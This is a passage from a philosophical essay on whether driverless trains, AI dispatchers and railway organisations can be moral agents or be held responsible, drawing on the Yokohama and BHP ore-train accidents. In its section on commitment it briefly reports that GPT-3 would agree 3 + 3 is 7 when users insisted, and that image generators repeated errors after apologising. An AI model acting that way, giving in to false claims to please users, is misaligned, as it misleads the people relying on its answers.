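One objection is that people do know that other people are conscious. A passenger has good evidence that the train driver is conscious, because her brain, body and evolutionary history are like his and because consciousness best explains her behaviour. He cannot prove this beyond all doubt, but if knowledge required such proof, he could not know that the train was real either.

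Another objection is that a concept may have conditions that are hard to verify. Himma argues that doubts about who is conscious make it harder to tell who is a moral agent, but do not change what a moral agent is. Leonard Dung makes the same point about moral patients by analogy with water, which would still be H₂O even if nobody could test the chemistry of most samples.

Gudmunsen accepts the objection about other people but rejects the one about water. He imagines a planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O and half is another compound, XYZ, and where nobody can ever tell them apart. On Dung's view, the inhabitants are wrong about half of what they call "water". Gudmunsen thinks it makes more sense to say their word covers both liquids. By the same reasoning, if nobody could ever know which other agents were conscious, "moral agent" could not refer only to the conscious ones.

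Gudmunsen restricts the challenge to non-human agents because people know that other people are conscious. He suggests that humans are specialised in interpreting other humans, so their success with one another is no evidence that they could recognise consciousness in a machine. The passenger's reasons for thinking that the driver is conscious mostly do not apply to a driverless train, which has no brain and did not evolve. Gudmunsen also draws on theories implying that some beings may be neither conscious nor not conscious, and so would neither meet nor fail a requirement that moral agents be conscious.

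The restricted challenge fits the comparison with water less well. The inhabitants of the imaginary planet have always used "water" for both liquids, whereas people have applied "moral agent" mainly to humans, whom they know to be conscious. If people on Earth had used "water" only for H₂O and then found a liquid they could not test, they could sensibly say they did not know whether it was water. A regulator could likewise say they did not know whether a dispatcher was a moral agent. Himma concludes that nobody is justified in calling something a moral agent unless they are also justified in calling it conscious.

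### Moral powers without sentience

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) approach the question through John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls held that someone counts as a full member of society, for purposes of political justice, if she has two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair principles of cooperation. The other is a capacity for a conception of the good, which gives her ends of her own to pursue. Rawls's definition does not mention sentience, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires it.

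Understanding and applying principles are cognitive abilities, so they seem possible without feeling. Acting *from* a principle, and not merely in accordance with it, is a harder case. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who are fair only while fairness suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar infer that a commitment's firmness when circumstances change is what matters, not how it feels. An automated dispatcher that shares delays equally between rich and poor districts from a principle of fairness, for example, will continue to do so after the operator starts to earn more from passengers in the rich districts.

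They say that an AI system could get this firmness from its training, from written principles or from a monitor that blocks rule-breaking actions. The monitor is a doubtful example. Train protection does not make the driving software committed to stopping where its movement authority ends, just as a guard does not make a thief honest by watching him. Train protection itself is firmer than any citizen, but it does not have a sense of justice either, because it understands no principle.

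The argument also has a narrower purpose than Semler's. Rawls wanted an account of persons that citizens could accept whatever they believed about the mind, so he could not rely on a disputed theory of desire or feeling. This justifies leaving sentience out of a political definition, but it does not refute Véliz's claim that caring requires feeling. The account of acting from principle is the useful part for moral agency, because Semler can use it to explain commitment without mentioning experience. The argument also conflicts with the organic view, since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a being with both powers would have valid claims on others even if it could feel nothing.

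### Two trains that behave identically

Two hypothetical driverless trains, far more capable than any that now exist, behave identically in every possible situation. Each brakes for a child on the line and can explain why. After hitting a man in thick fog, each acknowledges that it was going too fast, proposes compensation for his family and drives more slowly in fog from then on. One train has experiences, including something like dread and regret, while the other has none. A third train could behave in the same way but have only neutral experiences, so that it sees the child but feels nothing good or bad.

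The table gives each view's verdict, assuming that the trains meet every other condition that the view allows them to meet.

| View | No experiences | Neutral experiences only | Dread and regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himma | Not a moral agent | Doubtful, because it cannot feel shame | Moral agent |
| Véliz | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent | Moral agent |
| Semler | Moral agent | Moral agent | Moral agent |
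| Gudmunsen | Moral agent | Moral agent | Moral agent |

Véliz can point out that identical behaviour often hides a moral difference, as when one attendant holds the doors for the man with a stick out of concern and another does so only to avoid a delay. But the attendants would behave differently if the facts changed, because the second would let the doors close if the stick could not delay the train. The trains would behave identically whatever the facts were. Véliz therefore has to say that an agent's reasons can depend on something that would make no difference to its behaviour in any situation. Some people will find this plausible because they think it matters whether anybody is really sorry about the man in the fog, while others will see it as a reason to drop the consciousness requirement.

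The example may also be impossible. If functionalism is true of experience as well as belief, two trains whose internal states had exactly the same functional roles would either both be conscious or both lack consciousness. Requiring consciousness would then not exclude any train whose internal states had the same functional roles as those of a human moral agent.

If a train can be a moral agent without being conscious, a railway would have a reason to prefer one without experiences. A train that feels dread at every near miss and regret after every death can suffer, and it would be no safer.

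Nobody in this debate thinks existing railways are conscious. Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she says the same of rocks, and thinks anyone who claims algorithms are sentient has to provide the evidence. For Véliz, Himma and Torrance, this lack of consciousness is enough to show that no train in service is a moral agent.

Dropping the consciousness requirement would not make an autonomous railway system a moral agent. Semler argues that even the most advanced existing AI systems lack the mental states needed for action and have only minimal moral competence. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI agents have the two moral powers, and do not expect future ones to acquire them unless people design them to. An interlocking or a braking controller is much further from meeting either standard than the systems they discuss.

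The choice between these views would matter to a railway considering a much more capable dispatcher. If Semler is right, engineers could investigate whether the dispatcher was a moral agent by testing how it handled unfamiliar cases and whether it could explain its decisions. If Véliz is right, they would also need evidence that it could feel pain, which a railway safety case does not include.

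## Whether a railway system can be held responsible

Suppose a highly capable autonomous dispatcher sends a train into a group of track workers and kills two of them. The victims' families will want someone to answer for the deaths, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the dispatcher can feel pain. The families can hold the operator and its engineers responsible, but it is less clear whether they could sensibly hold the dispatcher responsible as well.

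People hold one another responsible in several ways. They blame a person, which usually involves resentment as well as a low opinion of what he did. They demand an explanation, expect an apology, and may punish him or make him repair the damage or pay for it. In his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson argued that resentment responds to the good or ill will that people show one another. People suspend it towards someone they see only as a problem to manage or treat.

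Today's driverless trains can do very little of what is expected of someone held responsible for harm. An event recorder stores speeds and commands that help investigators work out what happened, but the train cannot defend what it did. A recorded announcement can apologise for a delay, but the apology comes from the operator. The train owns nothing, so it cannot compensate anybody, and it does not make amends for the harm when engineers repair it.

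### The train that ran backwards

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on the Yokohama Seaside Line left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction. It travelled about 25 m and hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h, although the buffer was designed for 10 km/h. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021), the collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

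Two cables, one for each direction, carried signals to the train's motor controllers that set which way it ran. The outbound cable had probably rubbed against a steel rail in the bodywork since the manufacturer built the train in 2013, and it broke less than an hour before the accident. The train's next journey was inbound, so it used the other cable and ran normally. At Shin-Sugita, the station equipment then commanded the train to run outbound. The motor controllers received no signal on either cable, and their design made them keep the last direction they had received, which was inbound.

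As a safeguard, the station equipment waited for the train to confirm its direction before letting it depart. But the train's onboard unit took that information from a third cable, which was intact, so it confirmed "outbound". The train started to move eight seconds before the impact. Myanmar Digital News reported that three people were monitoring the line and that none noticed the reversal until the collision triggered an emergency stop.

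The board found that the train had no way to detect this kind of backward movement. The supplier had based its design on ordinary trains, where the crew would make an emergency stop. The operator, the train's manufacturer and the equipment manufacturer had not properly agreed on what each device should do, and it was unclear which organisation was in charge of making the parts work together. The board identified these failures without naming any individual, and stated that its purpose was not to apportion blame.

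The operator's president apologised. The Japan Times (2019) reported that services resumed after three days with drivers at the controls, and that the transport minister would allow driverless running again only once the company had found the cause and taken steps to prevent a recurrence. The company protected the wiring and changed the software so that the motors would run only when they received a direction signal. People explained the failure and apologised for it, and nobody seems to have thought that the train should be held responsible as well as repaired.

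### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about machines that keep learning after they enter service. The manufacturer and operator of such a machine may be unable to predict or control what it will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible. If the machine is not responsible either, nobody is. Matthias thought society would have to either accept such gaps or give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic.

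The Yokohama accident did not involve a gap of this kind, because the motor controllers had learned nothing and an engineer who traced the circuit with one cable broken could have predicted that the train would run backwards. The board criticised the companies for not analysing such failures systematically, and people can be responsible for ignorance that they ought to have corrected. Still, the accident shows that responsibility can be hard to locate even when a machine is predictable, because several companies may each design a part while none takes charge of the whole.

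A train that updated its own weights every night would fit Matthias's description better. If it gradually came to classify crouching people as luggage and then hit one, its engineers could not have predicted that particular mistake. But they could have predicted that nightly learning might make the detector worse at something, and they could have tested each new version before putting it into service. A man who lets a dangerous dog off its lead is responsible for the bite even if he could not have predicted whom it would bite. Matthias's argument is therefore strongest when engineers have taken every reasonable precaution and the train still learns something harmful. It is debatable whether that would be a gap in responsibility or an accident for which nobody is to blame, as when lightning strikes a signal box.

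### Punishing a machine

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, and asked whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be responsible. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they do not control the choices of a truly autonomous machine. The commanding officer does not control them either, and blaming him becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Sparrow argued that the machine cannot be responsible because only something that can be punished can be responsible, and only a being that can suffer can be punished. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

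Sparrow seems right that a train cannot be punished. An operator that scraps a train after a fatal collision takes away nothing the train values. Engineers who deduct points from a learning system in a simulator change its behavior but do not make it suffer. His claim that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment is more doubtful. People still blame a driver who dies in a crash he recklessly caused, though he is beyond punishment. Sparrow could answer that the driver was at least the kind of being that can be punished, but then he would need to explain why punishment matters more than other ways of holding someone responsible, such as demanding reasons.

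His conclusion about weapons also does not transfer directly to railways, because people already accept some railway deaths for which nobody is to blame, such as those caused by an unforeseeable landslide.

In the later *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to make a case that does not depend on punishment. He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A signalman who sends a runaway train towards one worker to save five cannot hand the decision to a colleague as he could a calculation. He may feel remorse for the rest of his life even if he is sure he chose correctly. Sparrow thinks engineers could give a machine only a shallow imitation of ethics.

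This helps explain why even a well-worded letter of apology from a language-model dispatcher would probably insult a widow, but it does not settle the case of a future system that kept its memories for decades and whose past mistakes affected everything it did afterwards. Such a system might have something like a life of its own, and Sparrow would then have to say what else it lacked.

### Systems that people can alter at will

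In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that no digital system can be a moral agent in the sense that government offices need. Their argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious. Government offices rely on officials who respond to rewards and penalties. People dread losing their freedom, their rank or their limited time, and this aversion is lasting and largely impossible to remove. Engineers can easily design an AI system to respond to incentives, but they can just as easily stop it responding. A developer, an operator or a hacker can change its character or delete the memory on which its aversion depends.

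Penalising an autonomous railway system is even harder when the system can be copied. Suppose an operator runs the same dispatcher on 40 lines and one copy causes a collision. Penalising only that copy leaves the other 39 with the same disposition, but penalising all 40 includes 39 that did nothing. Replacing the faulty copy with a version from the previous week would remove both the fault and all trace of the penalty.

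One weakness of the argument is that it depends on how easily people can change a system, which is partly up to them. Railways do not let staff rewrite safety software whenever they like, and a manufacturer could make an automated dispatcher's memory slow and expensive to alter. Schmitz and Bryson reply that even a system with fixed motives would be a poor colleague for human officials, because its power could grow far beyond theirs and identical systems would lack the variety of moral outlook that keeps an institution stable. These are good reasons not to employ such a system, but they do not show that it could not be responsible.

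The other weak point is the assumption that we hold people responsible mainly to influence behaviour. A dying man who confesses to an old crime can still be guilty of it, even though he has nothing left to fear.

Even so, Schmitz and Bryson's practical warning is sound. They use "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which people mistakenly treat a machine as responsible, and so fail to see that no person is answering for it. They think organisations create ethics sinks by choice and can avoid them, for instance by keeping clear lines of human accountability and making sure staff can check whether a system is working correctly. At Yokohama, clear accountability would have required one organisation to be in charge of the whole train.

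### The ore train that ran away

People can also hold the wrong person responsible. Schmitz and Bryson cite Madeleine Elish's warning that the human supervisor of an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for behaviour they could not really control. A runaway train in Western Australia shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022) describes an accident involving a train that belonged to the mining company BHP. The train had a driver, but automatic equipment held its brakes on and later released them. It was almost 3 km long, with 268 wagons. At about 03:40 on 5 November 2018, a connector between wagons separated, and the electronic brakes stopped the train on a slope. The controller told the driver to secure it with handbrakes, and he climbed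 down to apply them one wagon at a time.

The driver had not moved a handle in the cab, a required step that would also have applied the conventional air brakes. Only the electronic system was holding the train, and the devices on the wagons were designed to shut down after 60 minutes on battery power. When they did, the brakes released and the train rolled away. The train protection system detected the movement and sent brake requests, as designed, but the requests had no effect because of how the two systems were connected. A maintenance gang sent to help had meanwhile been putting handbrakes on a different train.

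The runaway reached 162 km/h. Controllers in Perth told the drivers of three trains ahead to stop and get clear. They then set the points at a crossover to derail the runaway, which left the rails at 144 km/h after travelling about 91 km. The derailment destroyed 245 wagons, two locomotives and 2 km of track, but injured nobody. The controllers' decision resembles the junction case, except that they could sacrifice property instead of a life. They were also people whom BHP could ask to explain their decision.

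The Australian Transport Safety Bureau listed the driver's omission as one of seven contributing factors. Four others concerned BHP. The company had introduced its new brakes without examining closely enough how they would work with its other systems, paid too little attention to runaways in its risk assessment, relied on drivers to remember the emergency procedure, and not made clear to them why the missing step mattered. The remaining two were that a connector was loose and that the train protection did not operate the brakes. Other drivers had made a similar mistake before. Like the Japanese investigators, the bureau said its findings did not apportion blame.

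BHP dismissed the driver, who took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. SBS's *Settlement after BHP train derailment* reports that the two sides settled confidentially, so the public never learned whether the dismissal was fair. The driver was only partly a crumple zone, because he could have applied the air brakes by moving the handle. But he apparently did not know that the electronic brakes would release after an hour, and knowledge is one of the usual conditions for blame. BHP knew that trains could run away, and it had far more opportunity than he did to find out how its brakes behaved.

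### Practices that might reach a machine

Some philosophers think that people can hold machines responsible in a limited way. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that there are several kinds of responsibility, and that some of the ways people hold one another responsible could extend to machines while others could not. He builds on recent theories such as David Shoemaker's, which distinguishes three kinds. An act is *attributable* to someone if it expresses his character. He is *answerable* for it if others can ask for his reasons and judge those reasons. He is *accountable* for it if others can fairly be angry with him for disregarding them.

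Attributability is the easiest of these to extend to a railway system. If one version of a detector regularly misses crouching people, the mistakes come from a lasting feature of that version, and an engineer can criticise it for them. An automated dispatcher that gave reasons for its decisions would seem answerable too, provided it had acted on those reasons. Anger at the dispatcher would be appropriate only if it could regard or disregard people, which depends on whether it can care about them.

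Tigard's approach explains why investigators can question an automated dispatcher without thinking that they could also punish it. Its weakness is that the parts of responsibility that extend most easily to machines are also the least distinctive of moral agents. An engineer can attribute a fault to a lasting feature of a bridge, for example, but that doesn't make the bridge a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders's notion of accountability without responsibility has the same weakness.

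### Commitment under changing conditions

Fleig-Goldstein (2026) proposes a more demanding test in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He argues that a system can be responsible for breaking a norm only if it is committed to that norm, and that obeying the norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for commitment. A driver committed to the speed limit sometimes breaks it by mistake, while a car with a speed limiter obeys it without being committed to anything.

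Fleig-Goldstein proposes that a system is committed to a goal if it has what he calls *meta-reflection*, meaning that it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. These limits can include memory, energy, time and misleading information. To test for commitment, experimenters choose a goal, make it easier or harder for the system to achieve, and observe whether the system changes its strategy when the old one is no longer the best available. They do not have to find beliefs or desires inside the system, which he thinks will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

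The test also measures how strong a commitment is. Let *F* be the set of conditions under which a system fails to do its best. One system is more committed than another if its *F* is a proper subset of the other's, meaning that the other fails to do its best under all the same conditions and at least one more. Suppose three trains have the goal of not hitting people. The first fails to do its best only in fog, the second in fog or when a camera breaks, and the third only on wet rails. The first is more committed than the second, but the first and third can't be ranked because neither set contains the other.

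The Yokohama motor controllers did badly by this standard. When they lost the direction signal, they kept using a rule that worked only if the signal was reliable. The electronic brakes on the ore train also did badly, because they released when their time limit ran out even though the air brakes were still available.

Fleig-Goldstein thinks that current language models have some commitments, though weak and unfamiliar. GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 is 7 if a user insisted, while GPT-4 kept giving the right answer. But some image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant, drew one with an elephant, and when users pointed out the mistake, the systems apologized and repeated it. A system that cannot correct an error after people have explained it is not a good candidate for responsibility.

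Because no agent is perfect, Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by the limits that cause them. His examples concern a motorist who misses a change in the speed limit:

| Kind of limit | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Excusable | Another car overtakes dangerously and takes up her attention | Wrong, but not blameworthy |
| Forgivable | She is upset about work | Wrong and blameworthy |
| Competence-undermining | She is drunk, and it happens twice more | No longer a competent driver |

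He suggests that the classes depend mainly on what the agent can improve. A limit is excusable if the agent could not reasonably overcome it and forgivable if it could. The third kind, incompetence, prevents the agent from improving enough. Engineers can change almost any of a train's limits, but the train itself can change hardly any. Its failures would therefore be either excusable or signs of incompetence, and almost none would fall into the forgivable class, the only one that involves blame.

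Engineers could run the test by disconnecting a camera or cutting a cable in a simulator and seeing what happens. Its main difficulty is that a system can do better on it because of adaptations its engineers made. After the accident, Yokohama's engineers added a rule that stops the motors when the direction signal is missing. The controllers now fail under fewer conditions, so by the subset measure they are more committed to running in the right direction, although the only change is that people have foreseen one more fault. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that this commitment is still much too weak for responsibility. But he also accepts that a perfect disposition to follow the rules in every context would amount to full commitment, so a train with a pre-written rule for every possible fault would pass. Critics who think a responsible agent must understand its rules, or have made them its own,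 will reject that conclusion.

### Choosing which practices to open to machines

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe describe the debate over machine moral agency as conceptually confused and of little practical use. They propose that philosophers stop asking which conditions a moral agent must meet and whether machines meet them, and instead ask how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume responsible participants.

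Whether a railway system can be held responsible may depend on the practice involved, and each practice can be judged without a theory of consciousness. Investigators might reasonably accept an explanation from an automated dispatcher if they checked it against the logs. An operator might license the dispatcher as it licenses drivers, with an examination, restrictions and the threat of withdrawal. A disciplinary hearing would achieve nothing that a software review could not, and it could help the managers who bought the system avoid blame.

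The questions Behdadi and Munthe propose do depend on facts about the machine, however. Whether we should accept its explanations depends on whether they reflect what caused its decisions, and whether it should apologise to a bereaved family depends on whether it could mean the apology. Their proposal still requires us to ask what a machine is, but divides that question into smaller ones that are easier to answer.

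### Where the law puts liability

The law already places liability on people and companies, usually the operator, the manufacturer or an employer. A court cannot order a train control system to pay damages, because the system is not a legal person. On main-line journeys in the European Union, for instance, the railway company is normally liable if an accident in the operation of the railway kills or injures a passenger, without proof that anyone was at fault.

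The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so trains already in service remain under the older rules. It makes manufacturers liable, again without proof of fault, for deaths, injuries and certain other losses that a defective product causes, and it explicitly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later through an update or continued learning, if it still controls the product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

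Under the directive, the manufacturer of a train that learned overnight to ignore crouching people could not escape liability merely because no engineer had foreseen the change. The injured person would have someone to sue, which closes much of the gap in financial responsibility. It does not close the gap in moral responsibility that worried Matthias, because a manufacturer can be liable without fault even if nobody did anything wrong. The defendant would also usually be a company, which can owe damages even when none of its employees is to blame.

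## Whether the railway organisation is the agent

Liability law usually assigns responsibility to a company rather than to the train. Philosophers looking for a moral agent could likewise consider the organisation, because "railway system" has at least four meanings. It can mean one train, the control software, the technical network (trains, signals and control equipment), or the organisation that runs the service, including its staff, rules and machines.

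A claim about "the system" may be true of one of these candidates and false of the others. At Yokohama, for example, the motor controllers worked as designed, and the main failures were the companies'. The table compares the four candidates on existing railways.

| Candidate | Response to moral reasons | Ability to answer for harm |
|---|---|---|
| One train | Only as far as its designers' rules allow | None |
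| Control software | The same, though a language-model dispatcher might respond to more | None, apart from any explanations it can generate |
| Technical network | Has more information than one train, but no part of it weighs that information morally | None, apart from its logs |
| Organisation | Staff can notice moral reasons and discuss them | Can explain, apologise, pay compensation and change its rules |

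List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an automated train in a tunnel as an example of a system that raises no new kind of risk, because its effects stay within a restricted environment. He suggests that some such systems are advanced tools rather than autonomous agents. The railway organisation is a better candidate for moral agency, provided it is an agent itself and not just a convenient name for the people who work there.

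### How an organisation can act

The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation is an agent because it has an internal decision structure. As Fourie explains, this structure consists of an organisation chart and decision rules, which together turn the acts and intentions of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Suppose an engineer reports a cracked rail, a manager estimates the delays and a director signs an order to close the line. Even if the director signs only because she wants to go home, the railway has closed the line for safety under the company's rules. A cleaner's signature on the same form would not close the line, because the rules do not give cleaners that authority.

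A railway's official structure may not match how its staff make decisions. If controllers ignore the rule book and do whatever an experienced colleague recommends, French's account could credit the railway with intentions it does not have. A railway may also lack a single structure, since one company may own the track while another runs the trains and a third maintains them. Virginia Held, whom Fourie cites, thought that a random collection of people cannot be morally responsible but that a collective with a decision procedure can be. Three companies with no procedure for deciding together would be at most three separate agents.

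List argues more generally that if nobody can make sense of an organisation's behaviour without treating it as an agent, people have a provisional reason to believe that it is one, just as they believe in gravity because physics depends on it. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. By this test, the pedestrians in a street are not a group agent, and neither are people who merely cooperate, such as workers on strike or passengers who help one another out of a tunnel.

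A railway that kept cutting maintenance under three successive management teams would be a better case, since its goal of saving money would explain the cuts even though the people had changed. A sceptic could reply that each new manager faced the same budget and made the same choice. List's argument supports group agency only if the railway's goals explain the cuts clearly better than the managers' individual choices do.

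### A board that overrules its members

List and Pettit also argue that a group can hold a judgement that most of its members reject. Suppose a three-member safety board's rule is to suspend the service if, and only if, a fault is both serious and likely to occur.

| | The fault is serious | The fault is likely | Suspend the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
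| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority views conflict with the board's own rule. If the board voted only on suspension, it would keep the trains running but have trouble justifying that decision, because the majority views about the fault require suspension under the rule. If it instead voted on the two facts and applied the rule, it would suspend the service even though Beth and Carl oppose suspension.

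Under the second procedure, the members' views on suspension alone do not determine the board's judgement. If Beth and Carl had thought the fault was neither serious nor likely, the members would still have opposed suspension by two to one, but the board would have kept the trains running. The members' views on all the connected questions together determine the board's judgement. List regards results of this kind as evidence that group agency does not reduce to individual agency.

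In extreme cases, no member shares the group's judgement. Suppose the board must suspend the service if the brakes, the doors or the signals are dangerous. Amir thinks only the brakes are dangerous, Beth only the doors and Carl only the signals. The board votes on each question separately and decides by two votes to one that each system is safe. It therefore keeps the trains running, although all three members believe the trains should stop. If the brakes then fail and kill someone, it is hard to find an individual who judged that the service should continue.

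The members may still be to blame, because they can all see the result and could reopen the vote or change the procedure. The example also does not show that the board is a moral agent, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule to three inputs and reach a result that matched none of them. A moral agent must also be able to recognise what is wrong with running a dangerous train.

### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

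List thinks of group agents as artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware". He adapts Rohit Parikh's idea of "social software", which treats voting systems and other institutions as computations that people carry out. List holds that agency can exist in brains, electronics or organised groups. If a company can be a responsible moral agent, then being artificial does not rule out a computer from being one.

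Pettit thinks some companies qualify as moral agents. They have compliance departments and ethics committees that judge what the company may do, and outsiders can challenge the company's reasons. He calls such an organisation "conversable". A bereaved family can write to a railway, argue that its speed limit near a school is too high and perhaps change its policy, whereas an interlocking cannot respond to arguments.

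The railway depends on its staff for its ability to respond to moral reasons. Gudmunsen imagines a workers' union that protects non-members because it would be wrong to treat them worse than members. The union can respond to this reason only because some of its members grasp it and raise it in debate. A union of psychopaths could not do this, nor could a union whose procedures filtered out moral reasons. Gudmunsen compares artificial systems to the union of psychopaths because they have no human members who could provide this ability.

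List replies that it matters only whether the organisation as a whole can respond to reasons, not how it does so. A computer would need a different mechanism, and he does not claim that any computer yet has one. This is a fair defence of the possibility, but it limits what the comparison can prove, because the fact that an organisation can respond to moral reasons through people is little evidence that a machine could do so without them.

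Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears*, set a stricter standard for corporate agents. According to LeBar (2019), they think a full moral agent must be able to act freely, recognise moral considerations and act on them, and have attitudes such as guilt and indignation. LeBar stresses that the collective itself must have these properties. A railway director's guilt after a fatal collision would therefore not count as the railway's.

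Björnsson and Hess defend the view that corporations can have equivalents of attitudes such as guilt. A railway's equivalent of guilt might be a lasting tendency to admit the wrong, compensate the victims and correct the cause. A tendency that disappeared when the director retired was probably hers, but one that the railway's rules and training preserved through a complete change of staff would more plausibly belong to the railway. Someone who thinks guilt must be felt will reject this equivalent, or will say that the organisation still depends on the feelings of its staff.

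Gudmunsen's and LeBar's points are compatible. An organisation can recognise moral reasons through its staff, provided that its structure lets what they recognise affect what it does. If a railway's drivers all know that a crossing is dangerous but its managers never read the drivers' reports, the railway has the staff it needs to recognise the danger but still does not respond to it.

### When software replaces the staff

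Automation can remove the people in a railway organisation, the connection between them and its decisions, or both. Suppose a driver on an open line often sees children daring one another to run across a level crossing. No train has hit anyone, but she reports the dares, and the railway lowers the speed limit for the hour after school. An obstacle detector may record nothing, because the children are always off the track by the time the train is close. After the railway replaces its drivers, nobody has decided to ignore the children, but nobody who could act on the reason to slow down learns of it any more.

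Automation also changes how quickly the organisation can respond. When a driver brakes for a person 220 m ahead, a member of the organisation responds to a moral reason within seconds. Without a driver, the organisation can respond only through decisions its staff made earlier, such as the values of *H* and *C* in the braking rule. It may still be a moral agent, since its staff can revise those values after an accident, but it can no longer recognise an unforeseen reason while the train is approaching.

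When a railway replaces its signallers and dispatchers with software, it loses people who can notice problems nobody planned for. A signaller may hold a train because a track worker on the phone sounds confused, and a dispatcher may notice that the same village always loses its last connection. Software could handle both cases if someone had thought to include them. Otherwise the organisation depends on complaints, which arrive later and mostly from people who know how to complain.

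Automation can make an organisation more responsive in other ways. A train can record every near miss, including those a driver would have kept quiet about, and managers can look for patterns that no individual driver would see. People also overlook things, as the three monitoring the Yokohama line did. The organisation's capacity therefore depends less on the number of staff than on whether the information reaches someone who understands its moral importance and has the time and authority to act.

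The time needed to review alerts is easy to underestimate. If software sent 10,000 alerts a day to two analysts who each worked eight hours, the analysts would have less than six seconds for each alert. The railway would nominally have people reviewing its automation, but they would probably miss the children at the crossing.

If software eventually replaced the managers and the safety board as well, the company could still own trains and pay damages, but it would be a moral agent only if the software had the capacities that its staff used to supply. If the software lacked them, no single job cut would end the company's moral agency, because the company would gradually lose its ability to respond to different kinds of reasons.

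List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives assume the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. Agreeing by contract to pay for harm does not settle who is morally responsible for it.

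### Mixed groups of people and machines

A railway might treat some of its software as a member of the organisation rather than as equipment. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects that people and AI agents may soon routinely work together in groups, and asks who should be responsible when such a group acts badly. He introduces the problem with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a workshop held by the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, included his talk on whether a mixed group can itself be blameworthy.

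Suppose a language model takes Carl's place on the safety board and votes as he did. Amir and Beth disagree about whether the fault is likely, so the model has the deciding vote on that question, and the service stops. Suppose also that a slight rewording of the engineers' report would have changed the model's answer and so kept the trains running. The board would then be less responsive to reasons than it was with Carl, even though most of its members were still human.

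Giving the model an advisory role would avoid this only if Amir and Beth examined its estimate. If they always accepted it, the model would have as much influence as it would with a vote. The organisation chart is therefore a poor guide to whether a group is mixed. It is better to check whether the people can find out why the model reached its answer, and whether they sometimes reject it.

Hakli and Mäkelä are sceptical about both components of such a hybrid agent. They use the argument from design against robots, and List reports that they also deny that collective agents are morally responsible. The argument from design may apply to collective agents too, since a government or a group of investors may set up a railway company and decide what it is for. Putting designed machines into a designed organisation would not obviously give the combination goals of its own.

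A defender of hybrid agents could answer that a railway's staff, unlike a train, can reconsider the railway's purpose. Staff might persuade the board to run an unprofitable night service because hospital workers need it. This answer holds as long as people keep that power, but it makes the hybrid's autonomy depend on its human members. Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about all-human groups, the people in a mixed group could still be responsible for their own parts in what it does.

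### Moral roles without moral agency

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) offers a way to study such networks without deciding whether they are agents. He distinguishes individual ethics, which concerns people's choices, from *structural ethics*, which concerns arrangements of people and things. Its practitioners examine how an arrangement produces good or bad outcomes, evaluate the arrangement and recommend changes.

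Brey calls a part of a network a positive moral factor if it helps to uphold a moral principle and a negative one if it works against the principle. A factor is intentional if somebody meant it to have that effect and accidental otherwise. On a railway, a buffer at the end of the track is an intentional positive factor for passenger safety, while a cable that rubs against a steel rail is an accidental negative one. Some factors affect outcomes directly, such as platform doors that keep people off the track. Others influence behaviour, such as a warning light that prompts a passenger to step back.

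The method suits accidents in which several parts that look harmless on their own combine to cause harm. It also explains why people treat these parts differently from staff. Brey points out that people can reason with a person, but can only build, alter or remove a speed bump. Similarly, an engineer can argue with a colleague who wants to leave a platform door broken, but can only repair or replace the door itself.

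Brey assigns responsibility only to human beings, so he does not need the disputed claim that a railway company has beliefs or feels something like guilt. But structural ethics therefore has less to offer when the individuals' responsibility seems too small for the harm. A structural ethicist could recommend a better voting procedure for the board that kept its trains running against every member's judgement, but could not blame the board itself.

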